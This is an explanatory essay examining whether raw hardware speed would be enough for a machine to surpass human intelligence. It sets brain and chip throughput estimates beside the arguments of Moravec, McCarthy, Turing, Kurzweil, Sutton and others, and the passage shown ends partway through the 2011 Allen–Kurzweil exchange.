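# Whether hardware speed alone would let a parallel machine exceed human intelligence

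## What the argument from speed says

Brains and computers both process information with very large numbers of small parts, but the computer's parts are much faster. A nerve cell sends at most a few hundred signals a second, or perhaps a thousand in an extreme case, while the circuits of an ordinary processor go through about two billion cycles a second. Since about 1950, people have argued from this gap that a machine with enough of these fast parts, all working at once, should match the human brain and then surpass it. The mathematician John von Neumann compared brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), and writers have since repeated the comparison for newer hardware.

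Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain does its work at some rate R, measured in elementary operations per second.
2. A parallel machine, meaning a computer whose many processing units work at the same time, can run faster than R.
3. Rate of operation is what limits intelligence.
4. So such a machine would exceed the human brain in intelligence.

It is hard to deny that the brain works at some rate R, although estimates of R differ by many orders of magnitude. The claim that a machine can work faster is about engineering, and better hardware makes it easier to accept every year. The dispute is mostly about premise 3.

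Some people who built computers had good reason to believe the argument from speed. In an interview for Web of Stories, the computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that the machines available to early AI researchers were thousands of times too slow for what the researchers wanted to do. A program that needs a thousand times more operations than its machine can perform will fail, however well designed it is. But speed is only one limit among several, so the programs of that period might not have worked even on a machine a thousand times faster.

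The argument also has a gap where it moves from brains to machines. Suppose speed does limit the brain, so that a person whose nerve cells ran twice as fast would think better. That person would already have a brain's wiring and a lifetime of learning. To apply the result to a machine, one has to assume that the machine has some equivalent of both, and none of the numbered lines includes that assumption.

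### What counts as an operation

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends and receives signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre called the axon. The spike travels to synapses, the points where the neuron meets other cells. There it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If two inputs raise a cell's voltage and a third lowers it, their combined effect determines whether the cell fires.

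A transistor is an electronic switch that passes or blocks current depending on the voltage at one of its terminals. A circuit that multiplies two numbers needs a great many of them. The Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo points out in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018) that a transistor has three connections, while a typical mammalian neuron takes input from about a thousand other neurons and sends output to about as many. A ratio of their speeds therefore compares a switch with a device that combines about a thousand signals.

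Engineers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are larger units than the flip of a switch. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers stored to limited precision. Multiplying 3.1 by 2.4 is one FLOP, and adding 5 to the result is another. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. A program that imitates a neuron with a thousand inputs might multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, which takes about 2,000 FLOPs per update. At a thousand updates a second, imitating that one neuron requires about two million FLOP/s.

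Speed can mean either serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how fast a machine can carry out steps that each depend on the one before. Throughput is the total number of operations per second across all units working at once. A thousand clerks can add up a thousand separate bills in the time one clerk needs for one, so their throughput is a thousand times his. But they would be no faster than one clerk at working out a single loan on which each year's interest depends on the previous year's balance, because only one of them could work at a time.

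The brain has low serial speed but high throughput, because each step is slow but involves many cells. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, perhaps only a few dozen. Luo's example is a tennis player returning a serve, which takes a few hundred milliseconds from seeing the ball to swinging the racket. By the time the signals have crossed two or three synapses in the retina, parallel circuits have extracted the ball's position, direction and speed.

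Raw hardware speed is the number of elementary operations a machine can perform per second, whatever program it runs. This throughput figure already includes the speed of the individual parts, so multiplying a chip's FLOP/s by a million because transistors are faster than neurons would count that speed twice. Loose versions of the argument make this mistake easy.

The software determines what the operations accomplish. The same laptop can play chess or add up a payroll at the same raw speed, depending on the program. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts trained models as software alongside handwritten programs, and that broad sense is useful here. A trained model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that a learning procedure has adjusted over many examples. If the weights of a good image classifier were replaced with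 random ones, the chip would perform just as many multiplications per second, but the labels would be worthless.

Training produces those weights, and it takes far more computation than running the finished model once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label one picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, a billion times more. A chip that sustained 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would label a picture in 2.5 microseconds but take about 42 minutes to train the model. A machine can therefore be fast enough to run a system but far too slow to train it in a reasonable time.

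### The brain beside a current chip

Textbooks commonly give the brain 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters to the argument from speed, because the highest of these figures is less than twice the lowest. The number of synapses is less certain, with most estimates that Carlsmith collected falling between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>.

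Firing rates vary even more, and the choice among them can change a comparison a thousandfold. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10 spikes per second. He preferred 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Peak rates are much higher. Fast-firing human neurons in slices of tissue have reached an average of 338 spikes per second and an instantaneous rate of 453. Bostrom puts the peak at about 200 spikes per second, and Luo puts it at about 1,000.

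For a machine to set beside these figures, take the Rubin GPU, a chip for AI work that NVIDIA now sells in racks of 72. (GPUs began as graphics processors; their many small arithmetic units suit them to running and training AI models.)

| | Human brain | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | 61–99 billion neurons | 336 billion transistors |
| Connections per part | about 1,000–10,000 synapses | 3 terminals |
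| Rate of one part | typically 0.1–10 spikes per second, peak 200–1,000 | about 2 billion cycles per second (Bostrom's figure for a modern microprocessor) |
| Speed of signals | 120 metres per second at most | up to 300 million metres per second over optical links |
| Throughput | in dispute | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 2,500 watts, with its share of the data centre |

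The chip's power figure of 2,500 watts comes from dividing 100 megawatts by the 40,000 chips NVIDIA plans for in an installation of that size. By that estimate, one chip draws as much power as 125 brains.

Bostrom and Luo both conclude that the computer's basic operations are ten million times faster than the brain's, but their agreement is partly luck because they compare different quantities. Bostrom divides two billion clock cycles per second by 200 spikes per second. Luo divides ten billion arithmetic operations per second, more than one per clock cycle, by 1,000 spikes per second. At one spike per second, which is closer to a typical neuron's rate, the ratio with Bostrom's processor becomes two billion. The popular phrase "million times faster" is best read to mean only that the gap is enormous.

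The machine's advantage in signal speed is nearly as large, and faster signals allow a larger system. Bostrom calculates that if any two points in a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain has to stay below about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

The chip's throughput depends on the kind of operation and how it is counted. Rubin performs 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> on 4-bit numbers, which carry much less information each. NVIDIA advertises 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> for running models, but that figure depends on the chip skipping part of the work. The highest of these figures is nearly 400 times the lowest. Throughput also does not depend only on the number of transistors. According to NVIDIA, Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as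 its predecessor, Blackwell, but five times the 4-bit throughput when running models. NVIDIA does not treat peak throughput as all that matters, and devotes much of its account of the chip to moving data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

The brain's throughput is harder to state, because neurons do not perform FLOPs and any figure depends on how many FLOPs one counts per spike. NIST, the US standards institute, says the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. One Rubin chip is above the lower figure and far below the higher one, so whether premise 2 is true of a single chip depends on which figure one uses for R. Thousands of chips together exceed both figures.

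Brain size and activity alone are a poor measure of intelligence, even among animals. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. If every neuron counted equally and fired at a similar rate, the elephant should be much more intelligent than we are. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that 251 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a region the study links to control of movement and sensation. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, while the human cerebral cortex alone has 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. But a defender who makes this reply accepts that intelligence also depends on where the neurons are and what they are connected to, not just on their total number.

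### Three ways to exceed a brain

Premise 4 is also ambiguous, because "exceed" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates these with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A machine might do the same thinking as a person, but faster. It would reach the same conclusions by much the same route, in an hour instead of a week. Bostrom calls a mind that is much faster than a human one but otherwise like it a speed superintelligence.

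A parallel machine might do more thinking at once, as a large organisation does. This helps only when the work can be divided. In the guide's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching for the same fact would find it only slightly faster than one would. If the ten people had ten different facts to find, they would keep pace with the fast person.

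The machine might instead think thoughts of a quality that no human reaches in practice at any speed. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, which nobody attributes to speed alone.

Higher serial speed would make one mind faster, while higher throughput would let many minds run together. Given the software for one human-level mind, a machine with a throughput of a thousand times R could run a thousand of them at human pace. Whether it could instead run a single mind a thousand times faster depends on how quickly it completes the steps that have to wait for one another, which total operations per second doesn't measure. Neither kind of speed directly produces better thinking, so anyone who expects that from faster hardware needs a further argument for why more computation would improve the quality of thought.

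### Hardware alone, or hardware with the right program

The statement "this machine has enough computing power to match the brain" can mean two things. The modest reading is that some program, perhaps one nobody has written, would make the machine perform as well as a brain. The strong reading is that the machine will perform that well because it is fast enough. The modest reading can be true without the strong one, because a machine may have enough computing power while nobody knows how to write the program.

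Carlsmith holds to the modest reading. He estimates what hardware would be big enough "if you had the right software", and warns that such software may be very hard to create. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made the same distinction decades earlier in *Brain limits*. He expected hardware to exceed the brain in operations per second soon, and added that "the software remains a major challenge". As an example of progress, he cited a machine that IBM was building for 1991, with a planned speed of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. A single Rubin chip is now about 4,000 times as fast at 16-bit precision.

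Less careful texts move from a claim about computing power to a claim about intelligence, usually through a word like "powerful". They call a machine with the brain's computing power "as powerful as the brain", and then treat it as equally intelligent. Scientific American's *Computers versus Brains* says the machines "have won" because a supercomputer computed four times faster than the brain and held ten times as much data. This may be right about calculation and storage, if one accepts the estimate used for the brain, but it doesn't show whether the supercomputer could follow a conversation.

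Machine learning has made a third position, between these two readings, much more important. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Someone who takes this seriously can agree that hardware is useless without a program and still hold that hardware is the main thing, because enough of it will produce the program. But then the relevant threshold is the training compute, the total number of operations used to produce the model, rather than the brain's rate R. Training Carlsmith's image classifier took a billion times as many operations as using it once.

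## The view that computing power is the main missing ingredient

The idea that enough computing would lead to the right program is older than modern machine learning. Its best-known early defender is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for judging depth from pairs of camera images. The accepted view in AI, shared by his adviser John McCarthy, was that existing computers were fast enough and the field needed better theory.

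Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than human nervous systems, and blamed this gap for the poor results of AI research. He thought researchers were spending their time looking for shortcuts that would fit the machines they had, with no evidence that such shortcuts existed.

### A million times too slow

Moravec first compared how fast a person and a computer can process images. Early in vision, layers of neurons apply simple operations, such as picking out edges, to the whole image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as having a million pixels. The part of the cortex that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer that applies one operation, so he supposed that each image goes through a thousand of them. The eye takes in about ten images a second.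 That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

Moravec compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, then the standard machine in AI laboratories. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one of the visual system's operations to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, so it would need 160 seconds for a million pixels. The human visual system applies 1.6 million operations in that time, so the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced the figure to 100,000 because a program might not need every operation on every part of every picture.

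This comparison is reasonable because both sides do the same job. Its weakest step is multiplying by a thousand, which assumes that the visual cortex does as much work for its thickness as the retina. The result also depends on the software and on how the hardware is wired. Moravec estimated that the same job could take 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s if it were written in Lisp, a language popular in AI research, but far fewer if their parts were rewired for vision alone.

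The figure of one million comes from a separate estimate for the whole nervous system, in which he measured computing power by how unpredictably a system changes its state, in bits per second. A rock scores zero because its behavior is entirely predictable. He assumed that a person has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to change every millisecond. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, the total is 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits per second. The PDP-10's computing power was at most 10<sup>7</sup> bits per second, so the ratio is four million, which he gave as about a million.

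This second estimate is much weaker. A neuron that fires once a second, which is within the typical range, is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so its state is easy to predict. By Moravec's formula, it produces about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, which shrinks the gap from a factor of four million to about 50,000. He also calculated that the PDP-10's parts could reach 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second if someone rewired them for each task. With both changes, a 1970s mainframe comes out about twice as powerful as a human brain. This implausible result arises because the measure counts changes of state whether or not they accomplish anything. Moravec later dropped this approach. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and other readers, he wrote that counting the switching of neurons is not a very useful way to measure computation.

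Moravec expected engineers to close the gap quickly. In 1976 about $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He forecast that prices would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, reducing the total to a million dollars. He thought the machine would also need a network to connect the processors and languages to program them, and he sketched both.

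### Evolution and powered flight

A machine a million times faster still needs a program, and Moravec looked to animals for a reason to think people could find one. Octopuses and humans evolved large brains and eyes separately, from a shared ancestor something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with only a simple net of nerves. He describes a film of an octopus that finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl repeatedly, returning to its lair between attempts, then holds the bowl with three arms and pulls the cork with a fourth. Birds are more closely related to us, but they do some of their learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack. He also cited dolphins, whales and elephants.

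Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, concluded that designing something as good as natural intelligence cannot be impossibly difficult, because natural selection produced intelligence several times. A single occurrence might have been a fluke. This is decent evidence that the program is within reach, but it doesn't show how much work the program will take. Nervous systems have been evolving for about a billion years, and in his exchange with Hanson, Moravec estimated that natural intelligence took up to 10<sup>18</sup> "survival experiments". The animals owe their brains to that selection as well as to having many neurons, so they are not examples of hardware succeeding by itself.

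Moravec also compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", even a roof shingle. Designers found it easier to refine the wing once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from.

The comparison with aircraft engines is useful for suggesting that power should come first and refinement later. But while more thrust gives even a crude wing more lift, more operations per second may only make a crude program reach its wrong answer sooner.

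### Brute force and experiment

Moravec argues that computing power leads to intelligence both directly and indirectly. He claims that people already know brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lack only machines fast enough to run them. He also claims that cheap computing power would let researchers try many schemes that are now too slow to test, and keep the ones that work.

Chess is the best case for the direct claim. A brute-force chess program tries its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) attributes most of forty years of progress in computer chess to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. But he also credits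 a handful of good ideas that people found by trial and error, stored openings and endings, and well-adjusted rules for scoring a position. Deep Blue's team consulted grandmasters about the scoring.

Unlike most problems, chess also has rules that fix every legal move and define what counts as winning. A conversation program could generate every possible reply up to some length, but it would still need a way to tell good replies from bad ones, which is most of what we want such a program to do.

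The computation that brute force requires also grows quickly because, as Moravec himself notes, the number of designs to examine usually grows exponentially with the number of components. If each extra component doubles the number, a machine that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more components in the same time. He proposes working in stages, designing small parts first and then combining them into larger ones. This takes far less computation, but someone must choose the stages and judge the parts.

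The indirect claim is easier to defend. With faster machines, researchers could run competing schemes against each other and use the results to find improvements. Better compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions, and better algebra programs would save labour. These gains would in turn improve the tools. Moravec expected the early results to be clumsy, but he thought this route would produce systems as good as any that theorists could design, and sooner, because machines would do more of the work.

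But the indirect claim depends on more than hardware. Someone has to propose the schemes, decide what counts as success and use the results of each experiment to choose the next. Software might do some or all of this work, but then the machine needs that software. If a donor had given Stanford a million PDP-10s in 1976, and the staff had switched them on and left for good, the machines would have been no more intelligent a year later.

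### The pacing factor

In 1998, with two more decades of evidence, Moravec argued explicitly that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware. In his survey of computer vision, 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Extrapolating from the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

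Much of his evidence comes from a period he calls the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines, so the power available to each program stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990 it rose quickly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive robots across country. Chess programs had access to supercomputers throughout the freeze and kept improving.

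Chess was the exception that got the computing power and made the progress, but as Moravec says himself, its prestige also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, so computing power may not explain all of its progress. Software changed after 1990 as well. Early programs for reading print relied on detectors that people had built by hand for parts of letters, while later ones learned typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Faster hardware made this kind of learning practical, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the hardware and how much from the learning methods and the recordings.

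Hanson objected that the evidence came from a biased selection of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected computing power to limit progress there, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Success in the first group of fields therefore doesn't show that a lack of power was holding back the second. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and requires enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. This is a fair defence of the need for power, but it adds knowledge as a second requirement.

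Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's view, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but maintained that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time.

Moravec then worked through a simple model. A thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer whose power doubles every year, would have 100 million MIPS apiece in year 20. If the laboratory fired all but ten and spent the savings on hardware, each of the ten would have that much in year 14. He didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck and a larger group has more chances to be lucky.

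Calling computing power the pacing factor means that it is the scarcest ingredient at the moment, not the only one needed. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked its most important part, an estimate of how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without that estimate, nobody can work out how much sooner a faster computer would bring AI. He added that if a larger team never made its members less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately, wait for cheap hardware, and then hire millions of people.

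### Kurzweil's two requirements

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, often remembered for his graphs of falling computing costs, treats software as a separate problem from hardware. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has one chapter on matching the brain's computational capacity and another on achieving its software. In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He said the software was more controversial than the hardware, which many observers accepted would arrive within about twenty years.

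Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument. He expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, which means using detailed measurements to work out how it functions and then building something that functions the same way. He predicted that both hardware and software would be ready by the end of the 2020s, when a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person.

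He expected the software on time because, he argued, the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never uses this growth to estimate a date or compares it with the growth of hardware. Understanding might grow exponentially and still arrive decades late, and twice as many scans need not mean twice as much understanding.

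Kurzweil's forecast depends heavily on the brain research, as his figures for ordinary programming show. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that software productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year. At those rates, over 24 years programmers would become 16 times as productive, and a dollar would buy nearly 17 million times as much computing. If programmers had to write the software of intelligence without the brain research, it would lag far behind the hardware.

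### Programs that can use more power

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that computing power instead determines which kinds of program succeed. Most researchers work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

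He gives four examples. In chess, programs that relied on deep search beat those that drew on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks that learn from data replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

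Sutton's examples are striking, but he picked them with hindsight and doesn't count the methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. The methods that succeeded also relied on human ideas. As he says, modern vision networks still build in convolution, which means applying the same small pattern detector across the whole image, and somebody had to recognize that this suits images.

Sutton's lesson is partly about software. A program of fixed, handwritten rules gains little from a computer a thousand times faster. A learning program can use the extra speed to adjust more weights on more examples, and a search program can use it to consider more possibilities. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He argues that people should build these "meta-methods" and let them discover what the world is like. Someone who accepts this can hold that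 computing power matters more than any particular human insight about chess or speech, but they still need a learning method that works.

Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, came to this view more recently. In *Reflections on 2025*, he calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec (Albanie, 2025). As a vision researcher at Oxford, he had spent months designing specialised neural networks with built-in assumptions about their task. In early 2021, to his shock, a simple system that used far more training compute made his approach obsolete. He now thinks that Moravec's 1998 rule about hardware and AI performance still holds. Since the hardware due in the next few years will dwarf that of 2025, he doesn't expect progress to level off.

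Albanie's experience is good evidence that more computation can beat a more ingenious network design. But people also designed the simple system and its training procedure, so his experience doesn't show what computation can do without design. A blog reply, New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), objects that computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because the architecture of language models is too limited for more power to solve all their problems. Moravec could have accepted that and still recommended buying more computers, because according to his indirect claim, they would help researchers find a better architecture.

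## The view that the missing ingredient is the program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked what a computer would need in order to do well at the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. He judged that the computers of his day were probably fast enough, though they were even slower than the ones Moravec blamed for AI's poor results a quarter of a century later.

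### Turing's margin of safety

Turing wrote that the parts of the machines of his time that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover many kinds of speed loss, and thought the machines probably did not need to be any faster. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming".

The machines of 1950 did lack storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Turing leaned towards the low end and believed that people use very little of this capacity for higher kinds of thinking and most of it to retain visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer, which he programmed, held about 165,000 bits. He thought 10<sup>7</sup>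 bits was practicable with existing techniques and expected engineers to reach the capacity the game needed.

Turing, who produced about a thousand digits of program a day, also estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. Working every day, they would write about 10<sup>9</sup> digits. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simpler program that could learn as a child does.

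Turing's margin of safety compares the serial speed of one electronic part with that of one nerve cell. A part that is a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand neurons by handling them in turn, but this uses up its whole speed advantage. To keep up with 86 billion neurons, a machine would need about 86 million such parts working at once, far more than any computer had in 1950. The margin is therefore safe only if holding a conversation takes a tiny fraction of the brain's processing. Turing believed something similar about storage, but he didn't estimate how many operations thinking requires.

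Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. By 2000, an ordinary desktop computer had roughly that much memory and was far faster than Turing had specified. Yet Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, acknowledged that no machine was generally thought to have passed the test. This could mean that the program was missing, or that Turing had set the hardware requirement too low.

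### McCarthy's comments on Moravec

John McCarthy (1976), Moravec's adviser, disagreed with him in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, written that May. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He believed that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He called Moravec's claim that there were known brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false".

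One can share McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 without sharing his confidence in that year's computers. He was right about the ideas if any necessary one was still missing, but his confidence in the computers depends on an upper limit on the computation needed for intelligence, which he didn't give.

McCarthy did give a reason not to treat the brain as the standard. When Moravec argued for neural nets on the grounds that animals have them, McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach every possible design. If so, a designer might find a way of thinking that needs far fewer operations than the brain uses. Even a slow computer, for example, adds long numbers faster than a person with billions of neurons. But nobody in 1976 could say whether vision or conversation could also be done with so few operations.

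McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase in processing power that Moravec proposed. This is consistent with McCarthy's belief that existing computers might be enough, because researchers might need a fast machine to discover a program that would then run on a slow one.

### The slow-run test

McCarthy's last comment used Moravec's own estimates to argue against him. McCarthy pointed out that the PDP-10, at 160 seconds for each of the thousand visual operations, could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so "the brute force solution of the vision problem should be demonstrable". The KL-10 would finish in little more than half an hour with the sixteenfold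 saving that Moravec allowed for skipping unnecessary operations, and McCarthy thought the saving should be larger.

This comment implies a test that applies well beyond vision. A program that computes an answer on a fast machine will compute the same answer on a slow one, only later. Turing explained in 1950 that, with enough storage and a suitable program, one digital computer can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart". So if someone has a program that would match human vision on a machine a million times faster, they can run it on the machine they have and wait a million times longer. Matching one second of human vision would then take eleven and a half days, which is too slow for steering a robot but good enough for a demonstration on a stored photograph. If nobody can produce even one slow demonstration, probably nobody has the program.

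The test is a strong reply to Moravec's claim that the solutions already existed and needed only a fast enough machine. But it can fail when the program doesn't fit in the machine's memory. A program that needs 10<sup>9</sup> bits cannot run in the Manchester computer's 165,000, even with unlimited time. Adding tapes or disks helps but makes the program slower, and sometimes a program can recompute data instead of storing it. Carlsmith describes how Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Without such a workaround, the absence of a slow demonstration may only mean that the machine has too little memory.

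The test also fails if people can find the program only by running an enormous computation. ResNet-152, the image classifier from Carlsmith's example, needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture. A 1970s computer running at a million FLOP/s, with enough memory and the trained weights, would label one picture in under three hours, so the slow demonstration would succeed. But training those weights on the same computer would take more than 300,000 years. The program would then be missing, as McCarthy said, partly because the computer was too slow, as Moravec said. Researchers in 1976 also lacked the network's design and the large collection of labelled pictures.

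Slowness hinders ordinary programming as well. A programmer who waits almost two days for each result can test fewer than 200 versions in a year. That is enough computing to demonstrate a finished vision program but very little for developing one, which is a good reason for McCarthy's concession. The absence of slow demonstrations in 1976 is good evidence that nobody had the program, but it doesn't show whether better ideas or faster machines would have produced it sooner.

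### Faster computers and disappointing software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) wrote that he could expect to live to see a computer a million times faster than his own. He thought it might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years if Moore's law held, with the speed available at a given price doubling about every year and a half. He didn't think it irrational to wonder whether such a machine could do whatever his brain did. But he contrasted this prospect with what he called the "Great Shame" of computer science, that people don't seem to write much better software as computers get much faster.

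His example was a program that built a search index of the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour. On his new laptop, which was far faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. One cause was that the capacity of disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. Another was that doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time needed to solve it. If it quadruples the time, for instance, a machine a million times faster can solve a problem only a thousand times larger in the same time.

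Lanier also complained that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". Large programs accumulate old code, and small incompatibilities between their parts take up more and more of programmers' effort. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without intellectual achievements that nobody had foreseen.

The new laptop had many more files to index and so was doing more work, which weakens the indexing example. Replying to Lanier the following year, Kurzweil argued that software responds slowly mainly because users keep asking it to do more, and he invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could handle continuous speech.

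Kurzweil had a better answer to the point about problems that grow faster than machines do. The brain thinks in real time with connections that are, by his estimate, ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so its methods cannot require impossible amounts of computation. He added that neural networks and other self-organizing methods can produce complex behavior without the brittleness of handwritten logic. These are good reasons to think that a workable program exists, but they don't provide one. Kurzweil himself expected hardware equal to the brain to cost $1,000 by 2020, but did not expect the software until around 2030.

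The psychologist Steven Pinker, commenting for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, put the objection more bluntly, saying that sheer processing power is not pixie dust. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects speed alone to produce intelligence, but it is less fair to Moravec and Kurzweil, who each had a plan for getting the program.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that speed alone won't give us AI. According to a review, *Human Compatible, a timely warning on the future of AI*, he blamed software rather than hardware for holding the field back. In an interview with Aventine, Russell said that, crudely speaking, "the faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer". That is true of a program whose method is wrong, but not of a chess program that only lacks time to look ahead. His full answer was more moderate. When asked whether recent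 progress came more from hardware than from new concepts, he said it was a bit of both, and that researchers could use the new computing power because they had developed new algorithms, such as convolutional neural networks.

### Allen and Kurzweil

The best-known exchange on the subject took place in *Technology Review* in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. The singularity is the point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can predict what follows. In extracts reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Allen and Greaves say that to get there "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". They argue that people would also have to write smarter software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human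 cognition that research had barely begun to provide.

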